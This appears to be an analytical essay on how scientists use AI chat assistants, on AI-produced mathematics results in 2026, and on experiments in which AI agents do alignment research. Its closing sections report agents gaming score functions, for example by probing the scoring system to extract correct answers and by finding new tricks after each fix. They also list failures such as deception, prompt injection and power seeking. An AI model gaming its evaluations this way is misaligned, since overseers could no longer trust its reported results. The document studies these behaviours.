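In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than 580,000 research messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sorted the messages by activity, such as reading, coding or data analysis, and the researchers saw only the labels. This protected the scientists' privacy but meant that nobody could check the labels by hand. 许 (2026) notes this limitation in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s coverage.

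Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication made up 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). These averages weight each scientist equally, so a few people who send thousands of messages can't dominate them.

The scientists were probably keener on AI than most, since they had joined a programme that gives academics free access to OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, members must work at a university that does a lot of research, and either apply or be invited by a colleague who has joined.

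Google's figures look quite different. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), which compares the two companies' data, reports that data analysis and modelling accounted for 42% of scientists' interactions with Gemini, Google's AI model, and research communication for only 14%. Scientists may use the two products for different work, or the companies may categorize similar requests differently. Either way, the dominance of reading and writing may be specific to ChatGPT.

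Helping scientists read could still be one of the main ways a chat assistant influences the direction of research. A request to summarise recent work on a protein counts as reading, even if the summary gives the scientist the idea for her next project. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who wrote with language models cited slightly newer and less famous work, which suggests that this influence doesn't always favour older, well-known papers.

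### Who supplies the research question

OpenAI's most quoted figure is that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. This counts anyone who sent at least three such messages during the study, a low threshold given that the average scientist sent about 319 messages. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 1% of messages as idea work, someone who sent 319 messages and never asked about ideas would still have a 62% chance of being counted. Many scientists sent fewer messages, and the real error rate could be lower, but the 68% figure depends heavily on unchecked labels.

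The division of work within these messages is more informative:

| What the scientist asked for | Share of idea messages |
|---|---|
| Refine an idea she already had | 36% |
| Help with a specific question she supplied | 35% |
| Propose what to investigate | 23% |
| Unclear | 6% |

Scientists supplied the starting point in about 71% of idea messages, but the share depends on the stage of the project. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask AI what to investigate when they are exploring possible directions. When developing a specific research question, they usually bring the question or idea themselves and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it.

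This affects how to interpret the tests of AI-generated ideas. Tang and Yang's agents worked from five papers with no scientist to guide them, much like an assistant answering the 23% of messages in which a scientist asks for a proposal. When scientists bring their own ideas, they start from different places, so the results should be more varied. An assistant could still make their work more alike by suggesting the same popular method to everyone, but it has less influence over which questions they study.

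On the other hand, scientists ask for proposals when the direction of their research is most open. A single suggestion could decide what a laboratory does for three years, and so affect its direction more than hundreds of requests to fix a paragraph. Idea work made up about 7% of ChatGPT research requests in a separate OpenAI sample from June and July 2026. If that share applied to the 1,819 scientists, the average one would have sent about 22 idea messages, including about 5 that asked the AI what to investigate. Even that few could redirect a scientist's career if the scientist followed one of the answers.

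We don't know whether scientists follow AI's suggestions. Liao told *Nature* that how many AI-generated ideas end up in final papers is an important open question. 许 also reports that Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, worries that scientists who use AI for ideas will converge on the same popular topics. The usage data can't settle this because the study counts requests and doesn't track the topics scientists later pursued. To test Bik's concern, researchers would have to link the suggestions each scientist received to their later projects, then compare those projects with those of similar scientists who received none.

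OpenAI surveyed 251 programme members, and 98% of the 250 who answered a question about the pace of discovery expected AI to speed it up in their field. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out, this is a forecast and doesn't show that discovery has become faster. In the members' written answers, OpenAI identified 367 reasons for the expected speed-up. Of these, 52% were about finishing research tasks faster, 23% about finding more promising questions, and only 14% about exploring a wider range of questions. These scientists therefore expect AI to help mostly with carrying out research, and much less with broadening it.

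OpenAI reports that the 20% of researchers who use AI most in each field ask for longer tasks. Nearly 7% of their requests were for tasks that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% for other researchers. OpenAI describes this as taking on more ambitious work. That may be true, but a long task isn't necessarily adventurous. For example, cleaning a large, familiar dataset could easily take four hours.

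### Using AI where it already works

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions, including 78,135 on its coding agent, Claude Code. Scientists used Claude most in the fields and tasks where AI is theoretically most capable, and less for the tasks they considered most important for discovery, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

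This looks like the streetlight effect, but it could also be a sensible division of labour. Suppose a chemist spends half her week writing analysis code and the other half on a reaction nobody understands. If Claude writes the code, nearly all of her sessions will be about code, but she can spend more time on the reaction. Science would narrow only if she gave up the reaction for a problem Claude could help with, and her sessions would look much the same in both cases.

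Scientists also use AI that doesn't appear in any chat record. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines Gemini data with a list of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. It starts with about 15 million Gemini interactions, removes those unrelated to work, keeps those from occupations where research is common, and uses a classifier to identify the scientific ones. There must therefore be fewer scientific interactions than the 15 million in the headlines.

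The surveyed scientists used specialised models about as often as coding assistants. They mostly used language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data within a field. A study of chat assistants alone would therefore miss many of the tools biologists use to identify promising proteins or molecules.

### Seven hours saved

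The scientists in Google's survey estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week and said they put most of that time back into research. OpenAI's respondents estimated that their research tasks would take about 1.9 times as long without AI. The figure was 2.83 for coding and 1.35 for research administration.

These estimates may be too high. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that Google recruited its scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

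Among scientists who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its work. The most common difficulty in OpenAI's survey, named by 45.4% of respondents, was the time needed to check and correct answers.

How scientists use the remaining hours matters more for the direction of research. Most respondents to Google's survey said AI gave them better access to insights from other disciplines and reported broader research agendas and greater ambition in their fields. But nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu.

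Both answers could be accurate, since a field can broaden while its members become more cautious. Codreanu suggests that AI helps scientists bring together literature from several disciplines, which could broaden the field's agenda. Scientists may also be judging their field's ambition partly from the excitement around AI, whereas they know their own projects well. Their reports about their own work are probably more reliable, and almost half of those reports point toward caution.

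### More hypotheses than anyone can test

In the same survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years toward later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

The backlog may not be entirely due to AI, since a laboratory that lost a technician or a grant would also fall behind on its experiments. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. Having many bad hypotheses would do little harm if scientists could easily recognise them.

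A laboratory that can test all its ideas will explore their full range. If it has a backlog of good ideas far larger than it can test, though, the directions it explores depend more on how it chooses among them than on how varied they are.

Suppose a laboratory can run 10 experiments a year. Before it uses AI, it has 10 ideas and tests them all. Eight are familiar, meaning close to its earlier work, and 2 are distant. An AI assistant expands the list to 60 familiar ideas and 40 distant ones, so the proportion of distant ideas doubles from 20% to 40%. Every experiment costs the same. A familiar idea has a 50% chance of success and is worth 1 if it succeeds, while a distant idea has a 10% chance and is worth 10.

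| How the laboratory chooses | Familiar ideas tested | Distant ideas tested |
|---|---|---|
| No choice needed (before AI) | 8 | 2 |
| Highest chance of success | 10 | 0 |
| At random (average) | 6 | 4 |
| Highest expected value | 0 | 10 |

With the same list of 100 ideas, the laboratory could abandon distant research or do only distant research. If it abandons distant research, its work narrows even though the AI made its list of ideas more varied, and a study that measured only the ideas would record widening.

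Many scientists seem to lean toward that rule, since the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study gave more weight to an idea's probability than to its novelty. Ranking ideas by expected value isn't a reliable remedy, because it depends on guesses about discoveries that nobody has made. In the example, the distant ideas have the higher expected value only if a distant success is worth more than 5, so if the laboratory's director puts it at 4, she will test only familiar ideas.

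Codreanu is optimistic that AI could help choose among hypotheses, for example by scoring them on feasibility, novelty and expected value. Gamble notes that the hard part is deciding how to weigh these against each other. A long list also makes scoring errors more harmful, because the ideas that score highest will include many that the scorer overrated. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ratings of AI ideas fell after researchers carried them out, which suggests that this could be a serious problem.

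A shared scoring system could also make laboratories choose the same experiments. For example, if 10 laboratories have the same 100 hypotheses and each picks 10 at random to test, together they will test about 65 different hypotheses. If they all use the same AI model to pick the top 10, they will test only 10. Some repetition helps catch mistakes, but few fields need every experiment done ten times. Scientists might also use the same model to judge the results, since more than a quarter of those in OpenAI's study used AI to assess manuscripts.

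AI agents might give laboratories more varied advice if they knew more about each one. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes agents that draw on their past interactions with a scientist and on private data such as old lab notebooks, which could include unpublished failed experiments. But an agent that learns from a scientist's past choices may also steer her toward similar ones.

Cheaper tests would reduce the need to choose, but some tests are much easier to automate than others. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. Scientists in computational fields can often go from hypothesis to result entirely on a computer, although they may still run short of computing power or good data.

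Scientists' expectations roughly follow this pattern. OpenAI asked scientists to imagine a discovery that would take 10 years without AI. The share who thought AI would cut this to under three years was 31% in mathematics and statistics, 28% in computing and 10% in engineering. With only 250 answers in total, the gap between mathematics and computing is too small to be meaningful, and the size of the larger gap with engineering is uncertain.

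If tests stay slow in the laboratory and become fast on computers, scientists will have a reason to choose questions that a computer can answer. A biologist with 40 untested hypotheses might test the 10 that need only existing data and leave the other 30, which need animals, for later. Her backlog would increasingly consist of questions that AI helps her least with.

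## What AI's 2026 results in mathematics show

Mathematicians don't have to wait for slow laboratory experiments, and a computer can check their finished proofs. In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. These results are the strongest evidence that AI can go beyond easy problems close to existing work. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will lead researchers to new questions, because people had already posed most of the problems.

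### How much AI has solved

Djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372, or about 234, as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems attempted.

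A success rate of 6% is impressive for problems this hard, and the attempts were cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution, much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

The release included 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models produced that ranking by comparing problems in pairs, so it isn't an expert consensus. But many experts agree that the results are important. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao published a declaration in which 25 Fields Medalists criticise AI companies but accept that language models can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics.

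A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he announced the result in four pages and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

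### Does AI mostly find counterexamples?

A single counterexample disproves a general claim. For example, a conjecture that every network of some kind has a certain property is false if one such network lacks it. Computers are good at searching through many candidates, so AI's success might come mainly from finding counterexamples rather than from understanding why something is true.

The numbers don't support the explanation that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. If it were, counterexamples should make up a much larger share of AI results than of human results. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, Djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. That gap is too small to show that AI favours counterexamples less than people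 do, since even with 100 AI results the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

Counterexamples can also require deep ideas. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, for example, give 12 such pairs. He conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with more unit-distance pairs than he conjectured possible.

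Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to look for such an arrangement. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper for one of the field's leading journals "without any hesitation".

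### How far the methods travelled

A famous problem may be solvable with familiar methods alone, so these problems' fame doesn't show how original the proofs are. Three of OpenAI's October results suggest that AI can be original in quite different ways.

The first concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in slivers along the strip's edges that get narrower further up. OpenAI's model proved that there are none beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

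This "quasi-Riemann" result shows that the number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most about x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis gives a limit of about x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, these limits are roughly 10^14 and 10^8. The October result was a big advance, but it was much weaker than the one that followed in November.

The method was less novel than the result. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper's stated contribution is to make two existing comparison methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes). One early online commenter described its originality as "nothing much". But the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined anyone could prove such a strong partial result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

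Tang and Yang's agents also tended to combine existing methods, and their ideas mostly stayed close to the papers they started from. The quasi-Riemann paper shows that combining known methods can still produce a result that experts considered out of reach. The result may have taken unusual effort, since OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure used for most of the release.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain something newer. Suppose many people each choose a colour from a long list, and each rule links two people so that one person's colour determines the other's. If all the rules can be satisfied at once, finding a solution is easy. You pick a colour for one person, follow the rules to everyone else, and start again with another colour if the rules conflict. The conjecture says that if nearly all the rules, but not all of them, can be satisfied at once,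 it can be extremely hard to satisfy even a small fraction of them.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent years trying to prove this conjecture. In messages her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Such a code rewrites a short message in a longer form so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Researchers in this area had relied on a few standard codes, and she didn't recognise this one, which is built recursively.

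Ding and colleagues would classify the new code as object novelty, whereas the quasi-Riemann paper is closer to recombinant novelty. But Moshkovitz was giving first impressions on the night of the release, and she found the paper on the new code impossible to read without AI help. She also suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. The new code may be a powerful tool or an unnecessarily complicated way to get the result.

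In the third case, AI used an existing technique in unexpected places. Roman Sauer describes it in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to the release. To study a manifold (a curved space that may have many dimensions), Sauer sometimes replaces it with an object from ergodic theory, which deals with the long-run behaviour of changing systems. He used this trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in a later paper. Both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart".

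As in the earlier map of four fields, each solution is unusual for its subject, but the two subjects now share a method. If AI repeatedly applies a few powerful techniques across mathematics, individual papers could look more novel while the field's methods become less varied. Two problems are far too few to show that this is happening. Sauer points out that human mathematicians also rely on a small number of tricks.

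Mathematicians are more likely to comment on surprising proofs than on routine ones, so these cases probably aren't typical of the 372 results. The cases are still consistent with what some researchers report from their own work with AI. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Sahai (2026) says that the systems he has used already produce "beautiful new ideas", not just calculations or arguments that a strong researcher would already understand.

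### Answers that experts didn't expect

AI has also reached conclusions that most experts thought were false. One concerns matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers. With the method taught in school, the work for n-by-n tables grows as n³, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. Many researchers were confident that the best possible exponent was 2, which would mean that doubling n could multiply the work by only slightly more than 4.

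In October OpenAI's model found a method with exponent 9/4, using a completely different approach from the previous record's. In November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, as Aaronson describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). Even with the best method, doubling the size therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8. Aaronson had doubted his colleagues' confidence that the best exponent was 2, but he hadn't expected proving any higher limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

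Bao and colleagues found that language models rarely propose that an effect does not exist, which raises the worry that AI will just extend accepted beliefs. The matrix result shows that AI doesn't always do so, but mathematicians had already asked what the exponent was, so a model could try to prove either answer and keep whichever proof survived checking. A model that suggests hypotheses to a biologist first has to think of doubting the accepted view.

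### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

AI's progress has been more limited in the search for complicated elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is defined by an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians want to know which points on it have coordinates that are whole numbers or fractions. For example, (3, 5) is on the curve y² = x³ − 2, since 25 = 27 − 2. The line that just touches the curve there meets it again at (129/100, 383/1000), whose coordinates are also fractions. Repeating steps like this produces infinitely many such points from (3, 5) alone.

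A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points of this kind it needs, which is 1 in this example. High-rank curves are very hard to find. The last advance before AI took 18 years, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Claude then found curves of rank 30 and 31, and Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that it broke the record within days. In October 2026 Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on Mastodon.

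Claude's two records sped up progress toward a goal that people had already set. The more important question, whether ranks have an upper limit, remains open. A curve of rank 33 would not answer it, because there could still be a limit at 34 or 340.

The case shows that AI can break records quickly without settling the question behind them, even in a year when it proved much deeper theorems elsewhere. Human mathematicians haven't answered the question either, so the case doesn't reveal a weakness unique to AI.

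### Who chose the problems

Almost all of the best-known results answer long-standing questions. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about quantum computing in 2009, and AI proved it in November, as Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). Djbinder's ranking can include only problems that mathematicians already discuss, and its top 100 are the ones that attract the most attention. Solving 32 of them shows that AI can handle very hard problems, but not that it explores directions nobody else is exploring.

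The usual way of working with AI makes this more likely. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) describes it this way: a person finds an open problem that a respected mathematician considered worth writing down, gives it to a language model with some encouragement, and waits an hour or two. The person chooses the problem from an existing list, and the model looks for a method. Tang and Yang's agents showed a similar imbalance even when they were free to choose, and only 10.5% of their ideas included new research questions.

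People sometimes guide the method as well. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a set of open problems for testing AI, used to credit AI only with solutions it found without human help. Epoch AI changed this policy in September after people solved several of the problems by actively directing AI.

AI companies also have reasons to choose the same targets, since a famous problem brings more publicity than an obscure one. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, from the late 1970s, that certain formulas can't be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The two proofs give different numerical limits, so the second wasn't simply a copy. OpenAI may have finished its proof earlier and released it in response. Either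 way, both companies had spent effort on the same question, while many other questions received none.

But AI has also brought attention to neglected problems. Erdős posed thousands of questions in scattered papers and letters, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported using AI to go through 700 problems marked as open. The AI solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems must also have included many that few mathematicians were working on. This is a kind of widening, but only among questions people have already asked.

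Tao (2026) argues that mathematicians are using up good open problems faster than they can replace them, even though anyone can invent endless new problems. He compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. His example of a useless problem is finding the 10^10^10th digit of π, because the answer would probably teach nobody anything.

AI is also affecting which problems people work on. Noga Alon, who estimates that he solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, told Quanta that he has stopped trying because there is no longer any point. Experts like him might move to stranger questions that no list contains, which would broaden mathematics. Or they might stop publishing their best questions if they agree with Anderson that a list of open problems is "a bullseye painted on your field". That would leave people and AI with fewer good questions to start from.

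### What mathematicians have taken up from AI

The clearest cases of mathematicians building on AI's work involve its methods. Human mathematicians improved OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem within weeks. Bloom and three colleagues then used related techniques to disprove a version of another conjecture linked to Erdős, about the sums and products of every pair of numbers in a set. For example, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 different sums and 9 different products. Under the conjecture, at least one of these counts must grow quickly as sets get larger. Bloom's group found sets of real numbers for which both grow more slowly than expected.

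Leech and colleagues also point to one later paper that builds on the quasi-Riemann result. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the result, but they are weaker evidence of influence because they came from the same company and probably the same model.

Some of AI's answers lead directly to new questions. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation if it had access to the right source of yes-or-no answers. Most experts expected that it couldn't, but OpenAI's model proved that it could. A human expert pointed out that the proof doesn't give an efficient way to construct that source, so an obvious next question is whether an efficient construction exists.

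It is harder to judge whether AI can pose a question or build a theory that mathematicians will adopt. Most of these results are only a few months old, and even a very fruitful question might not attract much attention that soon.

Software such as Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no equivalent can check whether a conjecture is worth spending a career on. Nicholas Williams says in the Proofs and Prompts collection that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Developers can reward a model for each proof that passes a check, but they have no comparably quick signal for a question's value, which may become clear only after 20 years.

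Counts of solved problems also leave out the work of building theories. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes one of his own best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. Most of the value was in setting up the right concepts, which may not have answered anyone's open problem. The new code in the Unique Games proof could be similarly useful, but mathematicians will have to understand it first. Aaronson expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers once they understand them.

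### Why other sciences may differ

In mathematics, researchers can make thousands of risky attempts and discard the failures. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, but those attempts used little besides computing time. A laboratory that needed a month to test each idea would take 333 years to test 4,000. Even with the same model and success rate, a biologist would have to choose a few ideas in advance and would probably prefer those that seemed likely to work.

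Mathematicians also rarely need new data. Everything required to prove the Riemann hypothesis follows from known axioms, however hard it is to find. By contrast, a language model can't work out from existing papers how an untested drug affects the liver if nobody has collected the relevant evidence. It can suggest an experiment, but the research then has to wait for a laboratory to run it.

Checking takes work even in mathematics. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, 42% of OpenAI's results had a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. A certificate guarantees only that the statement written in Lean has been proved, so an expert still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. But checking the match is usually far easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument, and nobody has to repeat it each time the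 model tries a new proof.

Fields will therefore probably benefit to different degrees. A computer scientist looking for a faster algorithm can often test a candidate within minutes, so she can try many strange ideas. An ecologist studying how a forest will respond to warming may wait decades for the answer. Research that a benchmark can score, including some AI safety work, shares part of mathematics' advantage, although a high score is weaker evidence than a proof.

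## Experiments in which AI does alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It includes training chatbots not to agree with users who are wrong, and working out how people could supervise an AI model more capable than they are. In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did some of this research with little human help. Both times the agents got better results than human researchers, but only on problems that people had chosen and a computer could score.

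### Work with a score and work without one

Some alignment work has an obvious measure of success. If a model lies in 40% of test conversations and a new training method cuts this to 10%, the method worked, at least on that test. An agent can try hundreds of methods and keep whichever gives the lowest rate of lying.

Other alignment work has no score. For example, a company that wants to release a new model has to decide what would count as evidence that it is safe, which dangers its tests might miss, and what to conclude when results conflict. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the outcome an overall safety assessment, and warn that an overly optimistic one could lead the company to release a dangerous system before anyone catches the mistake.

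The difference is like the one between proving a conjecture and judging whether it is worth proving. It isn't sharp, since even a measured rate of lying depends on someone deciding what counts as a lie.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the April experiment, which is about supervising AI models that are smarter than their supervisors. A small language model, the teacher, acts as the supervisor and labels the training examples, often wrongly. The aim is to train a larger model, the student, on these labels so that it becomes more accurate than its teacher. In the main task, each example is a pair of chatbot answers, and the models judge which one people prefer.

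The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the student achieves after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, sharing findings and code. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. In the example above, the student would be right 64.6% of the time at the researchers' PGR and 79.4% of the time at the agents'.

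The gap is large, but the experiment's setup favoured the agents. The researchers only tuned published methods, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from selecting methods that happened to suit the test set.

The best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the method used in that trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers may therefore not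 have tested the best method on a commercial model.

Agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up.

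The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but agents found new tricks after each fix. Tests on unfamiliar data didn't always expose the tricks, because some also worked on the harder mathematics and coding questions.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the August experiment, in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already presented an agent that could reduce failures such as sycophancy with little human help, but the August study was much broader. The August paper's current title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is more cautious and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

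Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the same loop:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. It proposed a method and described it in a short paper, before it had any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for violations, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers.
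4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others.

Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. On each benchmark, a method scored the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that improve results on every benchmark. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gaps on three benchmarks would score (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 43%. If it closed none of the third gap, it would score zero.

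| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
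| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases they improved results in Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents difficult situations for another and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

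The methods highest on the leaderboard were not always the safest in these audits. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. Progress beyond the middle of the leaderboard therefore seems not to have reduced deception further. But Chen and colleagues audited only a few methods this way, and only for two of the failures.

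The original abstract also said that the methods preserved the models' general abilities, and the current one says they "largely" did. The change is justified because instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The study's check for lost abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is promising because people may want to use current models to align stronger successors. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

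### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods. Each had at least a year of experience in AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

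The agents' biggest advantage was learning from their results. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't fix even a small mistake. The agents' best method, by contrast, came from roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates success. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the top-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it was.

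The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the best method from each AI run closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues conclude only that agents can find promising methods for people to refine. The agents cost about $4 an hour for use of the AI model, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

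Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement one of the human proposals first, then improve it, or abandon it if something else clearly worked better. They did about as well as agents did in 30 other runs where they chose their own starting point. Both groups began by reading a survey of published research, so this doesn't show that human ideas were useless to the agents.

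### Whether parallel agents converge

Running many agents in parallel is less useful if they all try the same thing. In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. For example, one was told to use tools for examining the inside of a model, and another to change how much weight each training example received. A second team of nine agents got no directions.

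The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human score, but the directed team improved faster and finished much higher. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes proposing these directions as the only meaningful human role in the research.

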